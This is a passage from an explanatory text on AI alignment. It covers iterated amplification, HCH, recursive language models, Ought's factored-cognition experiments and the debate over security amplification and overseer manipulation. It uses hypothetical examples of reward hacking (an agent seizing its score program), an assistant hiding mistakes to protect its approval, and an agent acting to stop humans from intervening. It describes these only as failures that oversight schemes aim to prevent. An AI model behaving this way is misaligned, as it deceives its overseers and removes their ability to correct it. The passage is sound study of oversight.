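Designers can also limit what the model gets rewarded for. MONA, a method discussed on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), gives a model approval for each step when it takes it and doesn't let later rewards reinforce earlier steps. If an agent could spend a morning gaining access to the program that records its score, then collect perfect scores all afternoon, ordinary reward training would reinforce the morning's work. Under MONA, the morning's steps receive only the approval the overseer gives them at the time, and an overseer who can't see their purpose has no reason to rate them highly. This helps against plans that take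 several steps, but not against the answer citing page 71, which fools the group in a single step.

### Helpers for the judge

Reward also works when the helpers do something quite different from the model in training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling along these lines. A reward model learns from a user's feedback to predict how the user would score an outcome, so the user needn't score every one. Those predictions then serve as the reward for training an agent. The method is recursive because earlier agents help the user give feedback to later ones.

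The main example in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every round of feedback would take the user far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user judges the novel from these reports. Each helper's job is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train each one in the same way, with simpler helpers if necessary. The paper describes this as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation.

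This approach relies on work being easier to judge than to do. That is plausible for novels and research papers, but less so for a plan whose effects take ten years to appear. The user must also remember to check everything that matters. If no helper reports on whether the jokes are cruel, the author agent can make them crueler whenever that raises its score. The paper suggests having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. It doesn't settle whether the helpers' small mistakes grow into larger ones in the agents trained with their help.

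### Language models that call themselves

Language models now routinely split up work and hand the parts to copies of themselves. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code let a model assign tasks to sub-agents, which are other model instances with their own instructions.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system much like strong HCH. It stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to look at pieces of the input and call a language model on them, never reading the input directly. The variable name works like a pointer in strong HCH. With a loop in the code, the model can delegate thousands of tasks, whereas it could delegate only a few if it had to write out each one in words.

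In the main experiments, the top model was OpenAI's GPT-5, which called the smaller GPT-5-mini. By default there was one level of calls, so the helpers were ordinary language models that couldn't call other models. Zhang and colleagues also tried up to three levels. On a task that required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 58 with one level, 65.5 with two and 76 with three. Extra levels did not help Qwen3-Coder on the same task. It often made errors in its code, and each further level gave it more chances to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with two other models, reports redundant calls, long delays and much higher costs.

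*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) has the clearest version of weak HCH's structure. When the model calls itself, it pauses its current work and starts afresh with only the sub-question. The answer then goes back into the paused work. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how a model can learn when to call and when to return. The model reads only the part of the work it is currently in, much as each Hugh sees only his own question and the replies he receives.

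These systems differ from HCH, and from iterated amplification as Christiano and colleagues tested it, in several respects:

| | HCH | 2018 experiments | Recursive Language Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the question | Hugh | A hand-coded algorithm and its imitator | A language model |
| Who answers the parts | Hugh, with the same help | The model in training | A language model, often a smaller one |
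| Levels of calls | No limit | One at a time, building up over training | None to three |
| When the splitting happens | For every question | Only during training | For every question |
| What counts as a good answer | What Hugh would say | What the splitting rule produces | What the benchmark's answer key says |

The first row matters most for oversight. A recursive language model splits a question however its earlier training inclines it to, and nobody designed that training to make it answer as a particular person would with help. Human judgement plays only a marginal role. When Zhang and colleagues gave a later model, GPT-5.2, written hints on how to break up a set of hard reasoning problems, its overall score rose from 50.6 to 65.6 per cent. On the mathematics problems, it scored much lower with calls but no hints (5.6 per cent) than without calls (26 per cent).

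Distillation has appeared here too, in a different form. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 records of a large model working recursively, which raised the small model's scores on unrelated tasks by a median of 28 per cent. The small model learned how to manage the calls but still has to make them, whereas in iterated amplification the new model gives the group's answer directly. The researchers also did not repeat the process by having the improved model help train its successor.

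### What Christiano claims for the approach

If there is a known way to train a capable AI system that might pursue the wrong goals, Christiano hopes to use iterated amplification to build another that is about as capable, tries to do what its overseer wants, and doesn't cost much more to train. He does not claim to have a recipe for safe superintelligence.

He does not claim that the system could do everything a human can, that it could safely design its own successors, or that it would never misunderstand its instructions or cause a catastrophe by accident. He wants to rule out systems that work against the people they serve. A medical assistant that misreads a chart and orders the wrong drug has made a mistake of competence, but one that hides the mistake to protect its approval rating is working against those people. By the same standard, a delegate is working as intended if it pays a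 blackmailer because Hugh would have paid after consulting all his assistants.

The approach also comes in two versions, and evidence for one may not apply to the other. In the first, Hugh has perhaps fifteen minutes or a day with each question and can read as much as he likes. In the second, he sees only a few words at a time, to guard against misleading text. Christiano has thought the second more likely to stay safe as models improve, but it loses much of what makes human judgement useful. Hugh can recognise a friend's face or a clumsy translation at a glance, but may be unable to explain how. If he can see only a few pixels or words, he has to work out an explicit procedure for recognising them, and the system then learns that procedure instead of his judgement.

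If the safer method produced a much weaker or more expensive system, some developers would use the other method, and their less safe systems would end up running things like the power grid. Christiano therefore aims to match unaligned training in capability and cost, though he doesn't claim to beat it. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* argues that running the finished product should cost no more than running any other model, because the tree of assistants is used only during training. A recursive language model, by contrast, has to run its helpers for every question.

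The extra cost comes during training. If consulting the group costs ten times as much as running the model, the group has to evaluate fewer than one in ten of the model's answers to keep evaluation from costing more than running the model. The model must then learn to predict how the group would have judged the rest. The 2018 puzzle experiments needed about twice the usual computation, but they used a free, instantaneous algorithm in place of the human.

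## Can hard questions be split among people who each see a part?

The 2018 puzzles that tested iterated amplification came with a rule for splitting every question, but nobody has such a rule for most questions people care about. Research on whether people can split questions without one is called "factored cognition". Ought (2018) described its project as splitting up difficult thinking among individuals "who don't know the big picture".

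### The decomposition hypothesis

Suppose a good physicist could answer some question with ten years and a library. The decomposition hypothesis is that enough people with fifteen minutes each could answer it at least as well, even though each person sees only one small question and the answers to any subquestions they ask others.

Let Q(T) be the quality of the answer one person reaches after working for time T, and let G(n, t) be the quality n people reach when each works for time t. The hypothesis is that there is some short, fixed t such that, for every T, some number n makes G(n, t) at least as good as Q(T). If t could grow to match T, the claim would be trivial, because one person could do all the work. But n can be enormous, since training never runs the whole tree.

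The pieces also have to be self-contained, meaning that someone can solve them without any knowledge of the larger task (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). For example, someone could solve a piece of a physics problem without knowing that it had anything to do with physics. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, the engineers who design a car's battery know that they are working on a car and can ask questions of the people who design the chassis.

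The hypothesis is about what the group can do, and a very capable group could still give answers that nobody should trust. It also requires splitting to work at every level of the tree. If one essential piece can't be split further and takes a month to solve, the people working above it never get the answer they need.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought's first large test took place between September and November 2018. Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first programmer had ten minutes to work on a problem, using a shared document for notes and a code editor. Then another programmer, who hadn't seen any of the work, took over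 for ten minutes, and so on.

The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, so the same people working alone would probably have solved far more than four. The comparison is rough because the time was spread very unevenly. Fifteen problems had chains of five people or fewer.

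The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code. The mistake remained at the end because it was hard to find in ten minutes in a program that size.

One player later said that they sometimes opened a ten-page document full of earlier attempts, with no clear next step, and spent the whole turn reading. The player's best turns came when somebody had left a well-defined job that needed no understanding of the rest, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. So splitting the problem helped when someone did it well, but finding a job like that usually requires understanding the whole problem, and nobody had time to do that.

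This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The players had little practice, and they worked in a chain, where each person inherits all the earlier work, instead of a tree, where each person gets one question. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient than working alone when the players are inexperienced.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought later turned from producing answers to checking them, as an amplified group does when it scores a model's work. In one experiment (Ought 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations against it.

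The judges had not read the review. Each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step fell below a cut-off, Ought counted the whole claim as rejected. The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
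| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given 51 per cent. The table also overstates the method's performance, because Ought chose the cut-offs separately for each row after seeing the results. Three other settings for arguments with subclaims gave between 55 and 67 per cent. Ought called the method brittle and said that the results did not show whether adding subclaims made a difference. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

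One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with quotations in which Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the full review would have realised he meant immature adults, since one of them had finished college. But that evidence was scattered across the page, and the second expert couldn't fit it into a quotation of about 200 characters. Judges also often failed to notice when an argument was missing something, which is hard to spot when you see only one piece of it.

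Ought expected deeper trees to be more accurate and planned to show this, but two levels of argument about a single page are not enough to settle whether accuracy rises with depth.

### Summaries of summaries

A year later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried splitting a much larger task, using a trained model. A program cut a novel into passages, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, so nobody had to read a novel to give feedback. Wu and colleagues estimate that each piece of feedback would otherwise have cost more than fifty times as much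 to collect.

The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale of one to seven. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a six and just over 15 per cent got a five. On average its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

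Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single level of the process. A detail the model leaves out when summarizing a passage can't reappear in the summaries built on that one, and an error can carry through to the final summary. For example, the model summarized a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks the heroine for her hand as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes it obvious that he is asking her to dance, but the model was given only that passage.

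More training might correct that mistake. A harder case is a resentment that builds up through fifty slights, each too small to belong in the summary of its chapter. The person at the top never hears of them, although together they may be what the book is about. Hugh could ask for every sign of resentment, but only if he already suspected that it mattered. Wu and colleagues accept that dividing the text in a fixed way makes this worse, and that a learned way of dividing it might not solve the problem.

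### Small errors in long chains

Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the task has 1,000 steps that all have to succeed. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000.

An early experiment by EleutherAI, a research group, showed both the benefit of splitting and this cost. GPT-3 solved 15 per cent of arithmetic problems with one level of nested brackets when it answered directly, and 66 per cent when it worked in steps. With three levels of brackets, which required more steps, it solved 2 per cent directly and 17 per cent in steps.

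Small steps are cheap to repeat, however. Say five people attempt each step independently and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong, which happens with probability

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001.

The chance that all 1,000 steps succeed then rises from near zero to about 0.99, for five times as much work. For a million steps, five votes per step give only about a 0.00005 chance of success, but nine raise it to about 0.99. The number of votes needed grows very slowly with the length of the task.

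### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied this to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player has to move a stack of discs of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models usually managed five or six discs when they wrote out the whole solution, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

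Meyerson and colleagues used separate calls of gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, for each move. Each call received only a general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Several calls attempted each move, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

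The rule of waiting for a lead is more economical than a fixed number of votes, because easy steps finish quickly and only doubtful ones use extra calls. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case, then the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a two-vote lead would give about a 35 per cent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, while requiring a three-vote lead gives about a 99.9 per cent chance.

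Voting works well only if the pieces are small. Suppose each call made 1,000 moves instead of one, with a 1 per cent chance of error on each. Only about one call in 23,000 would get all 1,000 right, so the system would need a huge number of calls before any correct answer collected enough votes. The formula in Meyerson and colleagues' paper implies that the million-move task would cost more than 10,000 times as much this way as it does one move at a time.

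### Why five Hughs are not five opinions

All of this arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one person don't make independent errors. If Hugh believes that whales are fish, five copies of him will all say so, and the vote will be unanimous but wrong. Voting removes the slips that a person makes on one attempt and not on the next, such as a misplaced digit, but not the errors that come from what he believes, how he reads an ambiguous question, or what he never thinks to check.

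Even a few questions that fool every copy can ruin a long task. In the earlier example of a thousand steps with five votes each, if on average one step in 1,000 fools every copy, the chance of complete success falls from 0.99 to about 0.36. More votes can't raise it much, because even a hundred copies would be fooled by the same step.

Language models have blind spots of this kind even on a task as uniform as moving discs. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the same 10,000 moves twice and found no move that the model got wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one of them took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers included long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than if the errors had been independent. They had expected a confused model to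 produce such answers, so their system discarded them instead of repairing them. This reduced the shared errors but didn't eliminate them.

They also suggest rewording the question for each attempt and using different models. An HCH-like scheme could similarly consult different people, or have copies of Hugh approach a question from different directions. One copy might ask whether whales have gills while another asks how they feed their young. The answers could expose a mistake that a repeated vote would have confirmed. But if the scheme consults other people, its answers no longer depend on Hugh's judgement alone.

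### Tasks that come with a recipe

The Hanoi result is impressive engineering, but it is little evidence for or against the decomposition hypothesis, because Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and decided in advance that each step would be one move. They did this to test how reliably models carry out a plan, which they distinguish from having the insight to make one. A short conventional program could also solve the puzzle.

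Long multiplication, chess, the box puzzle and the checking of the Riemann proof all had the advantage that someone knew beforehand what the pieces were and how to combine the answers.

Book summaries have only a partial recipe. Anyone can cut a book into passages, but the cuts may split up important material. The film reviews had no recipe, so an expert read the whole review and built each argument by hand. In the relay, the players had to work out for themselves how to split the problem while working on it, and they struggled with this. Scientific discovery, economic policy and product design look more like the relay than like the Towers of Hanoi, and finding a useful set of questions may be most of the work.

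Recent systems let language models choose how to split a task, though GPT-5.2 did much better with written hints in the recursive language model experiments. Meyerson and colleagues describe a preliminary version of their system in which some model calls propose ways to divide a task in two and others vote on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers. But a model has probably seen long multiplication explained many times, so this falls short of finding a split that nobody has written down.

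A fair test would use questions that one expert can answer given plenty of time, but that have no known method for solving them. A group would then have to answer those questions in small pieces. Ought's relay came closest to this design and had the worst result.

### Knowledge that won't fit into a message

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out his doubts in 2018 in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. His general complaint is that the scheme has many adjustable parts and he can't find one setting of them all that makes it work. He writes that Christiano can answer some objections individually, but thinks the answers make other difficulties worse.

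The time limit shows how this might happen. If Hugh has a year for each question, he can learn some physics before he answers, but each training example takes a year to collect. If he has ten minutes, training examples are plentiful, but he can't learn physics. Perhaps the tree could make up for his lack of insight by trying an enormous number of ideas and keeping the best. The result would then depend on how well the copies of Hugh judge the ideas, and a larger search is more likely to turn up a bad idea that fools them.

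Yudkowsky has given calculus as an example of something that people with very little time each could not put together between them. Christiano replies that people can distribute whatever they can write down formally. One copy can hold the statement that a theory is the only one to satisfy conditions A and B, while a second copy works with A and a third with B. A mathematician's intuition takes her quickly to results she would reach slowly by following formal rules, but slowness matters little in a tree that nobody has to run in full. Christiano asked critics for a specific piece of understanding that could not be distributed this way.

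He is right about textbook calculus, but inventing calculus is different. A scientist working on a new problem may have dozens of half-formed ideas in mind at once, along with a sense of which have failed and why, and can't yet write any of this down for a stranger. Christiano accepts that it is an open question whether a group can hold that kind of knowledge between its members.

Skills that Hugh can't put into words, such as recognising a face at a glance, are even harder to spread across a group. Christiano concedes that these skills would be lost, but argues that the group could relearn them from data about the world, as Hugh once did. The hypothesis would then depend on whether people working in fragments can learn well from data, which is a different ability from solving puzzles by following rules.

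### The lesson of ordinary companies

A simpler objection is that firms are still bad at dividing up mental work when the problem is new, despite centuries of practice and strong financial reasons to do it well. Suppose a hospital orders software for its wards. The nurses know what they need but not what software can do, and the programmers know what software can do but not what the nurses need. Even after long, well-meaning meetings, the result is often worse than what one nurse who could program would have made. Factories do split work successfully, but only after somebody has worked out how to make the product. On this view, the relay results were predictable, and we should also expect HCH to fail on problems that have no known method of solution.

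Many economic explanations of waste inside firms rest on conflicting interests, such as employees protecting their careers and budgets. Copies of Hugh all want the same thing, but they could still waste work because they wouldn't all have the same information. Even in a small charity where everybody is devoted to the cause, one person can spend a week on work that a colleague's decision has already made useless. Unlike the charity's staff, the copies couldn't overhear each other across the office.

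Another reply is that a tree in which every person asks two questions can grow far larger than any bureaucracy ever has, and can devote most of its members to coordination because their labour costs almost nothing. This is less persuasive because organisations often become worse at new problems as they grow, and nothing in the experiments so far suggests that the trend reverses at some enormous size.

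The best reply is that copies can all start with the same training. A company has to teach its working methods to every new employee, who forgets some of them and leaves after a few years. With copies of one person or one model, somebody can spend months perfecting a method for splitting problems and writing useful notes, and every copy then has it. Human organisations have never had that advantage, so their record is a poor guide to its value. People could test a modest version by training a group in one shared method for several weeks, then giving them unfamiliar problems in ten-minute pieces. The relay volunteers had to invent their methods during the game. Some began to label their notes so that later players could see what to skip, and one group wrote down a plan to set aside whole turns for tidying the document.

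## Can the people inside the scheme be misled?

Copies of Hugh who start with the same training also start with the same weaknesses. If someone asks Hugh how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, he will probably say two. He knows it was Noah, and would say so if asked who built the ark. But the wording sounds familiar, so he answers the question he expected to hear.

The stakes are low in the Moses example, but other texts could mislead Hugh in the same way about things that matter. A bad argument might convince him, or a sad story might move him to approve something he would have turned down the next morning. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses "attack" to mean any series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating with whoever they are supposed to be helping, even if nobody wrote the messages for that purpose.

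### More questions, more accidents

Suppose one question in a million misleads Hugh badly. If he answers 20 questions a day, he will meet such a question about once every 137 years. In the ten-level tree of about 1.1 billion people, about 1,100 would meet one while the tree works on a single problem.

Many of these accidents would do little harm, because a wrong answer goes only to the copy who asked for it, and he may notice that it doesn't fit with the other answers. Voting also protects the group from random lapses, such as the irresistible urge to watch the world burn that Christiano imagines feeling on one day in a million. But voting wouldn't help against an argument clever enough to make every copy who reads it sabotage the work.

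Such an argument can also spread, because the copy it has convinced may repeat it in his answer to the copy above him. The extreme case is the universal answer, which makes everyone who reads it write it out again, but an ordinary bad argument has to reach the top only once. Hugh's questions also affect which texts appear in the tree. If he asks for the most convincing case for each of a thousand plans, he is asking for the sort of text most likely to fool him.

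### Wei Dai's human safety problems

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety who has argued with Christiano about these schemes for years, thinks human judgement probably shares two faults with machine learning. A program that has learned to recognise animals from ordinary photographs may fail on a photograph unlike any it has seen, and someone who knows its weak points can make it fail by slightly altering an ordinary one. Wei Dai calls the same faults in people human safety problems. People formed their moral instincts in a narrow range of situations, and he doubts that they behave sensibly far outside it.

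His example is a computer game in which a species of apparently conscious creatures has evolved by accident. May the player switch it off? Does it matter whether she saves the game first, or whether she ever means to start it again? What if an identical copy is running on the same computer? Most people have no instincts worth trusting about this. Always leaving the game running isn't a safe choice either, because it may use up resources that could have done more good elsewhere.

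Other researchers replied that people can notice when a situation is strange and reason about it explicitly, and that such reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in. The reader cousin_it thought the reasoning itself was the danger, because a grand theory of society may recommend killing a whole class of people, and then only a gut feeling that this is wrong protects against it. Wei Dai came to see instinct and reflection as checks on each other, though both can err in the same direction.

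None of this shows how wide the range of sensible behaviour is. But HCH would take people towards the edges of that range, because it would be built to answer questions that nobody has been able to answer before. Wei Dai adds that even a helpful AI system could lead people astray by producing, at their own request, moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

Christiano agrees that some inputs make people behave badly, but he thinks this problem is less urgent than building systems that try to do what people want. He also distinguishes the overseers who train a system from the user it later works for. A company can select its overseers, train them and control what they read, but it can't replace the user with someone more level-headed, because the system is supposed to find out what that particular user wants. So even if the company protects its overseers, someone could still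 talk the user into giving the system foolish instructions.

### How much should Hugh see?

One way to protect overseers is to show them less. A Hugh who can read freely for fifteen minutes or a day is a high-bandwidth overseer, and one who sees only a few words at a time is low-bandwidth. Everything a low-bandwidth overseer sees, including the question and the replies he gets, has to come from a limited list of messages. He passes on everything else by pointer, without opening it.

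Christiano feels fairly safe with 10⁸ possible messages, unsafe with 10³⁰, and unsure in between. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so the same range covers roughly 10 to 38 words of normal text. In a picture with sixteen shades of grey, it covers 6 to 24 pixels.

A short list is safer because people can test it. Christiano estimates that one person could test about 200,000 messages a year at thirty seconds each, so 500 people could test 10⁸ in a year. They would need 10²² years to test 10³⁰ messages. Testers who looked for weak points, instead of trying messages at random, would find them perhaps ten to a thousand times as often. They could also record Hugh's response to every message on the short list, so that a computer could look up his answers without him.

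The Moses question shows how splitting can help. Suppose one copy sees only "Who took the animals onto the ark?" and answers "Noah", while another compares that answer with the name in the original question. The names don't match, so the group catches a trick that would have fooled each copy on its own.

Reducing bandwidth can make the system less capable. For example, the French sentence "Il m'a posé un lapin" means "he stood me up", but its literal translation is "he put down a rabbit for me". A high-bandwidth Hugh who speaks French translates it easily. Low-bandwidth copies who see a word or two each are likely to translate it literally, unless one of them thinks to look for an idiom. Christiano writes that after enough rounds, the system may not know French at all and may only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary.

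He hopes it could recover many such abilities through explicit steps. To decide whether a picture shows a cat, copies could ask whether the animal has pointed ears, then whether two lines meet at about 60 degrees, and so on down to single pixels.

### A manual for overseers

Overseers of either sort would need written instructions. Christiano says that the person in his scheme must do something other than just "being sensible", because a group can go wrong through a series of innocent-looking steps. He has not published a complete manual, but his replies to Wei Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* contain some of the advice a manual would include.

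Much of it concerns how to split a question. If Hugh has a list of the user's values, he should ask a copy what to do given that the list is his best guess about them. The copy may then see that it is worth checking with the user. If he asked which behaviour is best according to the list, the copy would have no reason to check anything with her. Similarly, if the user wants toast, Hugh should ask a single copy to work out a fast way to make it together with the advantages and drawbacks of that method. If he asked only for the fastest way, the answer might involve switching off the smoke alarm.

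The manual would also need rules for when to refuse. Hugh might decline to answer if he can't tell what a question means from the part he sees, or if a text seems designed to hurry him. But if each copy wrongly refuses one question in a hundred, a group of a thousand will produce about ten needless refusals. The copies above also need to know what to do after a refusal, because rewording the question until somebody answers it would remove the protection that refusing provides.

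The manual would also include rules for keeping the system correctable. Researchers call a system corrigible if it is honest with the people it works for, volunteers information they would want, and lets them notice and fix its mistakes. In Christiano's example, a copy working backwards from a goal arrives at the step of making sure that some meddlesome human can't stop him. The copy should recognise that as a bad step, however well it serves the goal. The manual would also include advice on how to respond to threats.

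No manual can cover everything. Hugh has to read it and do his work in the time allowed for one question. A low-bandwidth overseer can't read even a paragraph of it, so whoever writes it would have to turn it into responses to single short messages. An error in it would reach every copy of Hugh at once. Christiano also admits that he doesn't know exactly what an overseer should do to keep the system corrigible. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might manage it today, but he is counting on better theory.

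### What security amplification would have to prove

Christiano's more ambitious idea is security amplification, which means combining people into a group that is harder to mislead than any of its members. Suppose each question has a complexity, k. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest question that misleads Hugh alone, and let k⁰ be the level at which questions become too simple to split. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, the group can split a dangerous question until every piece is below kᴬ, where no piece can mislead the copy who reads it. Any question that misleads the group must then be more complex than the simplest one that misleads Hugh. Repeatedly combining such groups into larger ones would keep raising the threshold until nobody could find a misleading question.

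For this to work, Christiano has to establish five things:

- a procedure for splitting questions;
- a suitable definition of complexity;
- that every question above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones;
- that all questions below k⁰ are safe;
- that a group behaves well if all its members do.

He offers a tentative definition of complexity. Imagine that Hugh makes up questions at random, using many different methods, and let µ(Q) be the probability that he comes up with question Q. Then

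k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so common questions are simple and rare ones are complex. Half the time, Hugh's method is to make up a question, imagine someone splitting it, and take one of the parts.

Suppose the original question is whether the Spanish flu was a cause of the Great Depression, and Hugh splits it into 16 parts. One part is "When did [a] happen?", where [a] is a pointer to the flu. If all the questions that could lead to this part have a total probability of S, Hugh will come up with the part itself with a probability of at least

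½ × S × 1/16 = S/32.

The part is therefore simpler than the original if the original makes up less than 1/32 of S. "When did [a] happen?" easily meets this condition, because a great many questions about history lead to it. A part so specific that anyone could guess the original from it would probably not.

Christiano says there is "no way" that this is the right definition. Even with a better one, splitting might not stop some misleading texts. Hugh doesn't have to read all of a long argument, since copies can check steps of the form "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" But the argument might convince him, then convince him again when he reviews how it convinced him, and so on at every level, so further splitting would not help. Christiano isn't sure that such an argument would count as misleading, since Hugh endorses every step. It would be misleading if one of its premises were false and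 Hugh had no way of finding out.

The last requirement is also in doubt, because faithful copies can still go wrong together, as they did with the list of a client's values. If the group keeps whichever ideas seem to work, it may end up with ideas that are good at spreading.

Christiano later concluded that his procedure for splitting questions could not provide security by itself, although he still found the general approach plausible. Discussion then largely stopped, and a reader who searched the main online forum for the two technical terms found one passing mention in three years.

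### Wei Dai against Christiano

Wei Dai objects in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that helping someone is a skill like translation. Hugh can't articulate much of what he knows about it, and he can use that unspoken knowledge only when he sees the whole request.

Suppose a user tells her assistant that the cake has to be gone before Tom gets home. Hugh knows she is planning a surprise party, so he takes the cake to a neighbour's fridge. A low-bandwidth copy who sees only "make [object] gone" may put it in the bin. He doesn't ask what she meant, because nothing he can see suggests a second meaning. Wei Dai expects such overseers to take instructions too literally without realising it. He thinks they would also lose some of their sense of how to keep the user in control, because that depends on the same unspoken knowledge.

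Christiano suggests that the system could learn what it lacks from outside, by reading or by asking people. Wei Dai replies that asking people leads to the same dilemma. The system may mislead the outside person if it shows her large pieces, but she can't use what she knows if it shows her only small ones. He also asks what the low-bandwidth copies contribute if they can only follow literal instructions, since engineers might as well train a model on language and helpfulness directly.

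Christiano considers a cake in the bin a mistake of competence, like the medical assistant's misread chart, and he wants to rule out hiding such mistakes. If the system is honest about its mistakes and competent enough to make few serious ones, people can correct it, and each correction makes the next one easier. He thinks Wei Dai's concerns bear mostly on whether the system would become competent enough. This answers the cake example well, but it is a weaker answer to Wei Dai's point about control, because a copy who doesn't understand what the user would want to know can leave her uninformed without deliberately hiding anything.

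They also differ over whether someone must list every kind of misleading input in advance. Wei Dai considered a related plan in which an amplified overseer inspects a model during training. He argued that a strong case for the plan's safety would need a complete list of the ways to fool the overseer and a means of catching each. Christiano wants security amplification to remove weaknesses without anyone having to discover them first, partly because an opponent may be cleverer than the defenders and may know of weaknesses they have missed.

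For single messages, Christiano seems to be right. Testers can try every message on a short list without sorting the dangerous ones into kinds. But this testing covers only the weaknesses that come from Hugh, and Christiano acknowledges that training can introduce others. Wei Dai also compares splitting questions to programming, where every line can be correct and the program still wrong. Nobody can test every combination of 10⁸ messages, so someone would still need an argument that covers them.

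It is even more doubtful whether low-bandwidth overseers could be competitive, meaning about as capable and cheap as systems trained without such precautions. Some researchers who otherwise favour amplification think it unlikely, and would prefer to filter out strange inputs and let people read the rest. Christiano hopes that enough copies of an impoverished Hugh could still reason their way to almost anything, given access to outside knowledge. If amplification works at all, he sees about a 50 per cent chance that it will rest on a small set of simple questions that researchers understand, and the same chance that it will rest on something messier learned from people.

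Experiments with high-bandwidth overseers are relevant to both versions. If people with ten minutes each can't split up a problem, people with ten words each won't be able to either. If the people with ten minutes succeed, someone still has to show that the problem can be split into much smaller pieces.

### How persuasive can a machine be?

Wei Dai expects manipulators to have an advantage over defenders, because success at persuasion is easy to measure. An engineer training a system to manipulate people only has to check whether they changed their minds or took the intended action. Training a system to protect people is harder because it requires telling manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Refusing to listen to anyone would protect a person from manipulation, but it would also stop them from learning from others.

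This also limits what experiments on persuasion can show about overseers. If an AI system raises more money from strangers than professional fundraisers do, that is a reason not to rely on one person's common sense to resist persuasion by a capable system. But it doesn't show that the system misled the donors, since good reasons and tricks can both raise donations. It also doesn't show how a trained overseer would do with a manual, assistants to consult and permission to refuse. She might resist much better, but she would also face a system trained on overseers like her, perhaps over millions of rounds.

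An overseer may also have to judge a system more capable than she is. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calculates how well oversight would work in a chain where weaker systems supervise stronger ones at each level. It measures the gap in capability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52 per cent of the time against a system 400 points stronger than the overseer at the bottom of the chain, and less often against stronger systems. These figures come from a model of contests between systems, so they don't measure how often a trained person would be fooled.

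A direct test would have AI systems argue for both true and false claims and score overseers on how well they tell them apart. Ought's film-review experiment worked this way, except that people wrote the arguments. Its judges were hard to fool partly because they were hard to convince of anything, even true claims. Training overseers to be suspicious could easily have the same effect.

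## What happens when AI systems compete to convince the human?

In the earlier example of the hundred-page design document, the amplified group missed a mistake because nobody asked about page 88. Debate is a training scheme that rewards a second AI system for finding such mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) after trying to understand amplification better.

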